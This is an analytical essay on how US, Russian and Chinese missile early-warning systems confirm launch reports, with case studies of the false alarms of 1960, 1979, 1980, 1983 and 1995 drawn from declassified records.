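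The motor of a long-range missile is usually still burning at that moment, and the impact point is only a forecast. A rocket that will put a satellite into orbit or drop a test warhead into the sea may still look threatening. Marsh expected crews to recognise a test shot several minutes later, when the projected impact point turned out to be in the ocean. A dummy warhead on a threatening path also passes this step.

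Crews can resolve some of these cases sooner by comparing the event with launches they already know about. The instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches into three types:

- Type 1 launches could become reportable events, and the sensors will probably detect them.
- Type 2 launches cannot become reportable events, but the sensors will probably detect them anyway.
- Type 3 launches are research rockets, which the sensors might detect although nobody expects it.

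The domestic category also includes returning crewed spacecraft and scheduled foreign launches from US or Canadian test ranges. For foreign tests elsewhere, the crews depend on intelligence or on notice from the government conducting the test. Marsh writes that NORAD's Intelligence Center usually told the commander about scheduled tests.

This comparison can identify a harmless rocket that every sensor has correctly detected. It fails if the notice never reaches the people on duty. It could also help an attacker who fired under cover of an announced test. Perhaps for that reason, NORAD, in Marsh's account, treated even a known test as a regular launch, calculated its impact point and continued the normal procedure. If the notice is already at hand, the comparison should take very little time, though neither Hayes nor Marsh says how much.

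### A second satellite and a second kind of sensor

A single satellite can establish the direction of a heat source but not its distance. A second satellite, viewing from another angle, gives a line that crosses the first and fixes the source's position in three dimensions. Under the instruction, an area's satellite coverage is rated green, the top rating, only if the whole area has stereo coverage. The second view can expose glints, though not large fires, as false alarms. It can also reveal a fault in one satellite's detectors and gives a better estimate of the launch point. If both satellites are already watching the area, the check adds almost no delay. Marsh describes software that automatically tries to merge several satellites' reports into one message.

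The stereo rule is used to rate how well the satellites cover an area, and its quoted wording does not forbid a crew from reporting a launch that only one satellite has detected. An area's overall rating is the worst of its scores for sensors, processors and communications. A site must report an outage at once if it lasts, or is likely to last, more than two minutes. According to USSTRATCOM, sites did not report shorter outages. Two minutes is long in this setting, because Marsh allowed at most that much time for the entire initial report.

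Dual phenomenology requires a different type of sensor, usually radar. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a US Space Force directive, states that the output of the infrared satellites cannot by itself provide unambiguous homeland warning. It describes the satellites and the ground radars as separate systems that both help confirm an attack. The principle was therefore still in force eleven years after the instruction, although the directive does not set out the steps.

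After a satellite detects the heat source over Siberia, crews wait for the missile to rise above a radar's horizon. Marsh put this second detection at 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. Blair's timetable puts the radar reports between minutes 10 and 15, which is the safer assumption for a missile from the Russian interior. Once the radar detects a solid object on a path that matches the satellite's report, crews can rule out sunlight, fires and most faults in a single sensor.

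Marsh estimated how much protection this gives. She assumed that all the sensors together produced one false alarm a year, at random times. Two false alarms would then fall within 27 minutes of each other about once in 19,500 years. She thought the real risk was even lower, because the two alarms would also have to come from different kinds of sensor and agree on the launch and impact points. But the calculation assumes that the alarms are independent, and alarms caused by a research rocket or a shared computer fault would not be.

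Confirmation also depends on both kinds of sensor covering the same place. The instruction rates each kind separately. A kind is green if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come, yellow if it covers at least 25%, and red if it covers less. If satellites and radars each covered exactly 75%, both would be green, but they could overlap on as little as half the area. In that case, a launch from the other half could set off only one kind of sensor.

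For a missile launched from a submarine, the second detection, by radar, may come too late to be useful. Marsh calculated that on a 12-minute flight, radar confirmation would come between 2.5 and 6.5 minutes before impact. She thought carrying out a launch order would realistically take six minutes, so the president would have at most half a minute to decide, and no time if the radar reported late. A flatter flight path leaves even less time because the missile stays below the radar's horizon for longer.

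### Getting one report to everyone

These steps overlap in practice. The satellite crew sends its first report long before a radar can confirm it, and relaying the report introduces further errors.

Sites send each message over two paths at once, which makes it more likely that a copy arrives. One path is fast but would probably not survive an attack, and the other is slower but more robust. If the fast copy reaches the correlation center, which matches reports from different sensors, software there discards the slow copy when it arrives. Otherwise, one missile could appear as two. Discarding the duplicate adds no delay, because the center already has the message.

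A single missile can still be counted twice after duplicate copies of a message are removed. The instruction lists a reporting error called a "double release", in which a site sends the same launch under two track numbers. Marsh adds that the display may show two launches if a satellite and a radar place one launch in different spots. Debris can make four or five missiles look like 30. An inflated count could make a harmless launch look like a deliberate attack. Removing duplicates also does not correct errors in a message's content, since both copies contain the same error.

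Under two-action release, an operator in peacetime must take two separate actions to send a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes stresses that this differs from the two-person rule, which requires a second person to agree. One operator can perform both actions within moments. The procedure prevents an operator from sending a report by accident, but it does not protect against automation bias, because an operator who wrongly trusts the computer will press the button again. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may allow release with a single action.

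The site that first detects the launch also opens a voice conference. Its operator announces a launch report, says whether there was one launch or several, names the country of origin and, if the region's procedures require it, lists the areas at risk. In the 2004 version, the operator also gives the direction and the earliest time of impact. The Missile Warning Center then asks the other processing sites in turn for their reports. Each can agree, give only the details that differ, or say it has nothing to report. The center summarizes the information it considers most accurate, leaves out what it judges invalid, and polls the main recipients to confirm that they heard.

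This exchange can catch a processing error at one site, a misheard message or a report that never arrived. It is less effective against a bad satellite signal. The mobile ground stations that the instruction lists in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan receive data directly from up to three early-warning satellites. If two stations process the same satellite's data, their agreement shows that their computers treated the signal alike, but it doesn't confirm that a missile exists. A site with nothing to report may disagree, or it may have no view of the launch.

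The poll may also be incomplete. If a participant does not answer, the caller announces "Nothing Heard" and goes on to the next. The instruction warns the center to expect no response from some users, particularly during real events, because they may have more urgent work. Hayes and USSTRATCOM give no duration for the exchange, but Marsh allowed about two minutes for the first conference on a homeland warning, including a call to the sensor site.

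If data lines or the command center's computers fail, sites can pass the same event data by voice in a fixed format. This is slower and adds the risk of mishearing.

### The commander's assessment and the three conferences

Under the instruction, the commander of NORAD then assesses what the reports mean for attacks on North America, and regional commanders report on attacks on US forces and allies in their areas. The head of Strategic Command takes over if the responsible commander cannot make the assessment. The instruction also requires a separate assessment of every nuclear detonation, even if commanders have judged earlier ones to be real. This prevents them from treating a false detonation signal as confirmed merely because the previous one was.

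A commander can weigh information that no sensor provides, such as intelligence reports or how strange it would be for an enemy to attack with a single missile. Marsh allowed about 30 seconds for the NORAD commander to declare high or low confidence, with high confidence requiring confirmation by more than one family of sensors. Thirty seconds is enough to see whether two reports agree but hardly enough to question how either was produced. If the earlier steps missed an error, the commander will probably miss it too, unless something about the situation makes the commander doubt the warning.

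Marsh describes three conferences through which a homeland warning rose in the 1980s:

- **Missile display conference:** A duty officer at any of four command posts could call one to evaluate a possible launch. They were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate.
- **Threat assessment conference:** The commander of NORAD called this if the threat still looked real. It brought in more senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order early steps such as preparing bombers for take-off. It would last about a minute.
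- **Missile attack conference:** This brought in the president and all the senior officers, and would take about another minute before the president began to decide.

The names have changed since. The 2004 directive refers to a Missile Event Conference, and the 2011 instruction to National Event and National Threat conferences. Marsh obtained these counts from NORAD:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
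|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Marsh counts only the middle column as missile display conferences. NORAD called routine conferences when, for example, a sensor produced unusual data after being moved or reconfigured. Six of the 999 possible threats, or about one in 167, led to a threat assessment conference. By 1985 nobody had called a missile attack conference.

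According to Marsh, in all six cases officers called the conference before the sensor sites had confirmed anything, and the sites' displays showed no sign of a launch. These were therefore not the warnings that had passed the most checks. By the time she wrote, the commander would probably have stopped at that point to look for a fault at NORAD. The zeros after 1980 may therefore reflect a stricter rule for calling the conference as well as fewer faults.

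In these counts, almost every possible threat went no further than the lowest level of the procedure. No real attack occurred, so the counts cannot show how the procedure would treat one, and a procedure so strict that it dismissed attacks would have produced the same seven rows.

Hayes points out that no comparable figures for recent years are public. He cites a typical volume of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at the Colorado ground station, and notes that the sides in recent wars have fired hundreds in a day. The crews doing the first checks are clearly busier than they were in 1983, but outsiders cannot tell whether more events now reach the higher levels.

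### Withdrawing a false report

If a site discovers that it has reported a missile that did not exist, it must immediately send a cancellation message and reopen the voice conference, though the rule sets no limit in minutes. In the 2004 procedure, the operator says "cancel" three times and identifies the report. The Missile Warning Center polls the other sites. Once they answer that all is clear, it announces the cancellation and checks that each participant heard it.

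Cancellation can correct an error that every earlier step missed, but only if someone notices the error. The cancellation may not reach a recipient who has left the conference. It also cannot undo what people have already done in response to the false report, although bombers that have taken off can return to base.

If a system fault caused the false report, the site must prevent further false data, if necessary by shutting down the equipment that distributes its reports until someone fixes the fault. This stops a persistent fault from producing repeated alarms. During a shutdown, the site cannot send warnings through that equipment, so users have to get warning of any real launch from another site.

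The instruction treats missed launches more harshly than false reports. A false report leads to a cancellation, but failing to release a report of a valid launch counts as a "mission failure". An operator who is unsure may reasonably conclude that sending the report is safer.

### Why theater warning tolerates more false reports

For theater warning, that preference is official policy. Shorter-range missiles arrive so soon that regional commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning. They want the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". Theater warning mainly lets people take cover, although it also supports missile defences and attacks on launchers. Sending troops to shelters for ten minutes because of a false report does less harm than a late warning, which may get them killed.

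Homeland warning has the opposite priority to theater warning, because a false report could lead a president to fire nuclear weapons. The difference also affects which sensors have to agree. The 2004 directive describes a theater system that processes infrared data and lists surface radars only as a possible later addition, while homeland warning relies on both infrared sensors and surface radars. Dropping the second release action in a crisis also fits the theater policy, but it saves very little time and makes accidental reports more likely when commanders have more reason to believe them.

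The two systems are not fully separate, and Hayes warns that a fault in the shared satellites or ground station could affect both. The errors listed in the instruction include "event mistyping", such as putting a theater missile in the wrong warning category. Correct typing is critical, according to the instruction, because it prompts certain actions at both the strategic and operational levels.

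Hayes recalls that experts in the 1980s took some comfort from the loose links between regional commands, which they expected to contain a local mistake. He fears that today's centralised system could pass on such a mistake and amplify it within minutes. He bases this fear on the system's structure rather than on an actual case. The NORAD commander would still have to assess a regional report before it became a warning of attack on North America. But the commander would be assessing it during a regional war, when a wider attack would seem more plausible.

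### Can a warning be unambiguous?

The instruction repeatedly requires homeland warning to be "unambiguous", as does the Space Force directive. Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and calls it "likely often misleading if not delusional" to design systems and make decisions as if it were not. Copple (2024) makes a similar argument about intelligence warnings in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, based on the attack on Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Copple argues that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security.

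The instruction may use "unambiguous" as a standard for the system to aim at. The same document states that mistaken reports will always occur, lists the kinds to expect and provides a way to cancel them. Officers also report a level of confidence, which would be pointless if every warning were certain. But the president hears the result, not the instruction. If an adviser calls a warning unambiguous because a satellite and a radar agree, the president may not learn what else could have caused both detections. The word can fairly describe the match between them, but it poorly describes what they prove about an attack.

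### What is known of Russian and Chinese checks

Neither Russia nor China has published anything like Instruction 534-16. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes a book on Russia's nuclear forces, edited by Podvig, which says that in normal conditions a satellite signal helps to activate Kazbek, the communication system that carries the leaders' orders. In a crisis, Russia would probably switch its command system from regular duty to combat mode, and the satellite signal might then matter less. Barrett and colleagues infer that Russia may not use satellites to confirm an attack in a crisis as it does in calm conditions.

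Combined with the rule that already allows an attack signal on radar data alone, this would reduce confirmation by two sensor types just when a false alarm is most dangerous. But it also reflects the limits of Russia's sensor coverage. During the daily gaps in satellite coverage in 2000, only radar could have detected an ICBM attack, so a strict rule requiring both sensor types would have made Russia dismiss a real one. Neither type covered the Pacific gap, so there would have been no warning there to confirm. The appendix dates from 2013, before Russia began launching its new satellites, so the rules may have changed since.

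China has both types of sensor, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably does not require them to agree before a counterstrike. They found that Chinese writers focus mainly on technical ways to reduce false alarms. In 2021, three researchers proposed combining several scans within the zone where the system predicts a target will be. Researchers connected with China's Air Force Early Warning Academy published studies in 2019 and 2020 on the causes of false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. This work corresponds to the detection step in the US procedure. It can make one sensor more reliable but does not provide a second kind of evidence.

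Richter and Tom's main concern is Chinese research on sensor fusion. If software combines satellite and radar data into a single verdict, operators may no longer be able to trace it back to each sensor. They could act on a confident verdict without knowing that only one sensor type had detected anything. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion does not rule out dual phenomenology. A command center could keep a separate assessment from each sensor type and use the fused result only as advice. Richter and Tom would count evidence of such an arrangement as a sign that China requires two independent confirmations.

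The rest of Richter and Tom's evidence is mostly indirect. They cite praise for the director of a research office in China's missile force who had removed security measures that slowed command and control. On the other side, President Xi Jinping affirmed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should stay involved in nuclear decisions, and in 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited past false alarms as an argument against automated retaliation. But keeping a person in the decision does not determine what evidence that person must have. Richter and Tom do not claim high confidence in their conclusion, and they are right to be careful. The absence of a published rule is weak evidence that there is none, since the US instruction became public only seven years after it was issued.

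Cruise missiles and bombers are harder for any of these states to confirm. Their infrared signature is weak, so satellites may not be able to back up a radar contact. Richter and Tom think that China wants to detect such weapons mainly to shoot them down, not as grounds for launching nuclear missiles. If so, the lack of confirmation is less dangerous than it would be for ICBMs. But they also cite a Chinese expert who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile from a conventional one after launch, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. Even if a second sensor confirmed the missile's path, it would not show whether the warhead was nuclear.

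## False alarms and what exposed them

Five false alarms between 1960 and 1995 show how these checks work. Sensors detected real but harmless signals from the Moon in 1960 and from sunlight on clouds in 1983. In November 1979 test data appeared on live displays, and in June 1980 a faulty chip inserted false missile reports into messages that should have contained none. In January 1995 Russian radars tracked a research rocket that resembled a US submarine-launched missile. Declassified records cover the 1979 and 1980 alarms almost minute by minute. Researchers rely on interviews and technical reconstruction for 1983 and 1995, and they have very little evidence for 1960.

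### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland, part of an unfinished US Air Force chain, picked up what looked like a Soviet attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the radar appeared to show dozens of missiles. Citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, it reports that NORAD went to its highest alert level before officials worked out that the radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a declassified official history, confirms only that the radar caught echoes from the Moon and that people quickly realized the report was false.

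The radar probably miscalculated the Moon's distance. A radar calculates an object's distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then a radar built to track missiles a few thousand kilometres away has sent many more pulses. If its computer matches the echo to one of these later pulses, the Moon appears to be a much closer object.

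Neither account establishes how long the alarm lasted, which check ended it or whether any forces moved, so the case supports only a narrow point. The echo was real, so measuring again would have produced it again, but knowing where the Moon was could expose the error.

### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 also began with a real signal, this time from satellites designed to keep out reflected sunlight. They viewed the US missile fields across the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low cloud had to pass through a long stretch of absorbing air to reach them. According to Forden and colleagues, this arrangement failed shortly after midnight Moscow time because the Sun, the satellite Cosmos 1382 and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main US missile field, were in line. High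 clouds over Malmstrom would have had little air above them to absorb the light. At such a low angle, they could also have reflected it in one direction instead of scattering it. The alignment can be calculated, but the role of the clouds is a guess.

A klaxon sounded in a bunker south of Moscow, and the early-warning system reported a missile launch. It then reported four more as sunlight reflected off one cloud after another. The later reports seemed to confirm the first, but all five had the same cause.

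Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker, whose crew had to validate satellite warnings before sending them to the main early-warning center. He judged the alarm false because it showed so few missiles. Forden quotes his explanation in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*: "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Petrov had repeatedly heard that the United States would open a war with a massive strike.

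Petrov's argument depends on the assumption that a real attack would begin with many more than five missiles, which he could not test that night. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of an attack was 50% before he considered the number of missiles, that sunlight always produces a handful of false launches, and that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with a handful of missiles. Seeing only five would then lower the probability to about 1%. If 1 in 5 real attacks would begin that way, perhaps to kill the leadership or blind the radars, the probability would fall only to about 17%.

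The popular claim that Stanislav Petrov alone prevented a war is doubtful, because the main early-warning center, the General Staff and the political leadership were all above him, and any of them could have rejected the warning. He could withhold his validation, but Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, since his later account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information. Forden suggests that Soviet commanders may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new and unique system. Ground radars could also have detected real missiles perhaps 15 minutes before they landed.

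Still, a validated warning would have reached those people at a bad time. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders worried that a NATO exercise planned for that autumn, Able Archer 83, was a cover for an invasion. The radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first quarter of an hour, whether or not there was an attack. Forden thinks that if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches instead of five, the Soviet Union might have fired. Petrov stopped the alarm early, when it was easy to stop. The best reason to value what he did is that no one knows how the later stages would have gone.

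The published accounts of the 1983 alarm mention no movement of Soviet forces and don't say exactly how long the alarm lasted. Forden estimates that the alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 probably lasted less than ten minutes each, but records from June 1980 contradict his estimate for that year's alarm, so his estimate for 1983 also deserves caution.

Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the system had gone into service with flaws. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup, which gave it stereo coverage of the US missile fields.

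### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack that came from a test scenario. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum, forwards Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account for President Carter. Brown reported that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles. A later National Security Archive posting gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, presumably including ICBMs. The scenario was designed to resemble an attack, and Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise it as false.

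Direct lines from the sensors exposed the false alarm. The satellites and some radars sent their data to the other command posts as well as to NORAD, bypassing NORAD's computers. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the sensor data did not support the display, and NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing.

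By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference judged that the attack was not real less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that it was confident no attack was under way. The six-minute and eight-minute figures may differ because they were measured from or to different events.

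By then, ten fighters had taken off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post had left without the president. Accounts disagree about the alert status of the nuclear forces. Brown wrote that nobody activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to Gulf News, the New York Times reported a "low level alert" at missile bases. Forden states only that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning.

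The claim of a full alert is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but he also had the records in front of him. Crews can receive a warning without anyone ordering them to a higher alert, which may explain part of the disagreement.

According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's new computers, and its output passed into the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. The Archive calls the usual story, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation and testing had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

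Low tension between the United States and the Soviet Union also helped. It made people somewhat sceptical of the alarm from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. When the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm, he wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Warning systems presented test data as real twice more within four months. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on 5 March a radar not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day, a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as real. NORAD called a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted. On 6 March everyone concerned had received 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights were on, and the participants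 were already connected by telephone. The fault was much the same as in November, but this time people knew a test was running, so they had an innocent explanation before the false data arrived.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the next serious alarm to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, and different command posts received different numbers.

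The first sign came on 28 May 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes 2,020 missiles appearing at the Strategic Air Command for six seconds and 9,000 appearing at the Pentagon's alternate command center for about as long. Nobody raised an alert. The fault returned on 3 June, at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington. Brown's memorandum and a NORAD talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, give this sequence:

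| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, and seconds later 200 |
| 2 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | Its display, having cleared, shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; 220 ICBMs then appear, all marked as having already landed |
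| About 26 | With a threat assessment conference now open, Pacific Command orders its airborne command post into the air |
| 28 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't match any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. People in the Pentagon could also tell without radar that 220 warheads had not already landed.

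NORAD's display stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route. As a result, NORAD's officers could tell the Strategic Air Command by telephone that they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

The bomber crews moved before these comparisons were complete, because the duty officer at the Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. Hart and Goldwater defended this as a prudent step that did not by itself lead to anything further. The length of the alarm is harder to defend. By their account, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference some 20 minutes after the command posts had stopped believing the displays, to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference had set consequences, and Pacific Command's plane took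 off because of it after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. A command history released by the National Security Archive records that the plane then stayed up on routine alert. The president's command plane taxied into position at its base near Washington but did not take off.

NORAD's engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred on 6 June, and a program they had installed to catch it did not work. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the alternate center's 2,020 and the Pentagon's 6. Bomber crews started their engines again, three days after the same equipment had misled the command. NORAD gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes, but the bomber alert lasted 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the alarm ended without a threat assessment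 conference and the president's command plane did not move.

The chip remains the best explanation, but the investigators never fully confirmed it. Random twos can turn zeros into 200, 220 or 2,020, but not into the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 of 6 June. The National Security Archive also cites a July memorandum in which Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests.

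Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to unleashing nuclear war, and argued that the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machine. Brown had drawn a similar conclusion in 1979, but by June 1980 he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", and he worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real warning. The senators also questioned whether the officers, who had recognised bad data, could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

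Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape instead of the system's design. He also thinks the same faults could have had worse consequences in a political crisis or during a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980, between the two alarms, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. If the warning system's own test data had reached the displays that evening, officers who checked the satellite data would have found real launches.

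Hart and Goldwater were right about the outcome, since the alarm never reached the president and nobody prepared to order a launch. But this happened in calm conditions, when the sensors had nothing to detect.

### The night call to Brzezinski

Much of the fame of these alarms comes from a story that Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became secretary of defense, retold in his memoirs. In it, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected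 nothing.

The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the call to Brzezinski to the alarm of 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better. Forden writes that the 1979 alarm began shortly before nine in the morning, which rules out a call at 3 a.m. The June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted long enough for three calls. The reported 2,200 missiles also resemble the strings of twos on the June displays, though no record of that night gives exactly that number. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which caused the 1979 alarm, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events.

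The records support only part of the story. A heading in a later National Security Archive collection quotes a note in which Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call of 3 June and found it "eerie". The note is evidence that he was on the call that night, but it does not confirm that Brzezinski received three calls or show how close he came to calling the president.

A call about a third alarm is better documented. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* covers 3 October 1979, when the Pentagon's command center called Odom about a submarine missile supposedly launched off Oregon. Odom later told Brzezinski that the experience had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The call to Odom is on record, but the evidence so far for the call to Brzezinski is a second-hand recollection, which probably refers to June 1980.

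### A research rocket, 1995

In the Russian alarm of 25 January 1995, the radars had detected a real rocket, so comparing the display with the sensors could not have settled the matter. The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues explain why it resembled a Trident, the US submarine-launched missile. Its first two stages fell away below the radar horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon, but its momentum carried it into the radars' view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then fired at about the altitude and speed of a Trident's second stage, and the nose cone came off at a similar point.

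*A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) reproduces the planned flight sequence. The nose cone came off 65 seconds after launch, and the fourth stage burned from 74 to 93 seconds, ending at an altitude of 156 km. All the suspicious events therefore fell within about half a minute. The payload then coasted to its highest point of 1,383 km, nearly 12 minutes after launch.

The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that ICBMs from the main US missile fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion at high altitude there could have blinded the Russian radars just before those missiles appeared, and the data fitted such an attack. Blinding the radars would take only one missile, so the small size of the threat, which had reassured Petrov, was not reassuring in 1995.

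Forden and colleagues think that computers at the radar sites almost certainly raised the alarm automatically. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects him with his top military advisers. Western analysts believe that Russia's satellites supplied the main evidence against an attack. The satellites were watching the US missile fields around the clock that year and would have detected an ICBM launch within minutes. They could not rule out Tridents launched from the oceans, which may be why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was close to its highest point, before ending the alert. By then the rocket had also nearly reached 1,350 km, the altitude for which Postol calculates the effects of a blinding explosion, and it had not exploded.

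Forden writes that Russia was poised, at least for a few moments, to launch a full-scale nuclear attack. But in the same article he is fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Russian experts have responded that the episode proved their system worked even under a grave threat. Activating the device opened a consultation, and nothing published shows that anyone prepared or recommended a launch. But Russia has never released the official details, so it may have come closer to launching than the published evidence shows. Unlike the US alarms of 1979 and 1980, the 1995 alarm reached the head of state while it was still going on.

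Forden refers to a notification issued before the launch. It should have prevented the false alarm, but was evidently not enough to stop people from raising it.

The United States had two similar but much less famous alarms. On 3 October 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, a radar picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. This alarm led to Odom's call. The other came from the Soviet training launch of 15 March 1980. Odom (1980) records in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of the missiles might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Both alarms led to threat assessment conferences. They also contradict Marsh's statement that the sensor sites had shown no sign of a launch in any of the six cases from 1977 to 1983, because in these two a sensor had detected a real object.

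### What exposed the errors

In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay between the sensors and the displays, and people found it by looking at data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. They could do this because satellite and radar data reached the command posts by separate lines. A system that sent both through one shared computer would have lacked this check, even with excellent sensors. It also helped that satellites and radars work on different physics, but this was not decisive because neither had raised an alarm.

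The 1995 alarm is the closest of the five to a test of dual phenomenology. The radars had detected a rocket, and the satellites supplied evidence about whether it was the start of a larger attack. In 1983 Petrov had no second sensor he could consult in time, so he relied on the size of the reported attack. Forden argues that satellite data showing no launches settled three of the four alarms from 1979 onwards. The declassified records support his view that the satellites were important, but Brown also cites the radars, and Hart and Goldwater give equal weight to the erratic numbers.

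The size and pattern of an apparent attack are a less reliable check on a warning than sensor data. They exposed the false alarms of 1983, when five missiles were too few for a real attack, and June 1980, when the random series of twos made no sense. But they didn't expose the 1979 alarm at first, because its scenario was designed to look realistic, and in 1995 they made a single rocket look more suspicious. Judging a warning this way depends on a theory of how an enemy would attack, and that theory may be wrong.

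Political context alone was not enough to determine whether any of the alarms was real. In 1979, low tension was a reason to doubt the warning. In 1983, the political situation made the warning easier to believe, and Petrov had to judge it false despite that.

Newness deserves more attention as a factor in false alarms than it usually gets. The Thule radar belonged to an unfinished chain, NORAD had only just brought its computers into service in 1979, and the Soviet satellites had been operating for about a year. In 1995 the radars were old, but nobody had launched that type of rocket from Andøya before. Designers cannot remove errors they have not yet seen, so an alarm from a new system deserves more doubt than the same alarm from one that has run for years, though five cases are too few to establish how much more.

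### The alarms missing from the record

Researchers can study only the false alarms that were caught and later disclosed. The public did not learn of the alarm of 28 May 1980 until 2012. NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but it had kept no record of these events before June 1980. Forden and colleagues found that some Russians still denied that their country had ever had a false alarm. The missing cases probably include many that an officer dismissed in seconds, so the famous alarms may make routine checks look weaker than they are.

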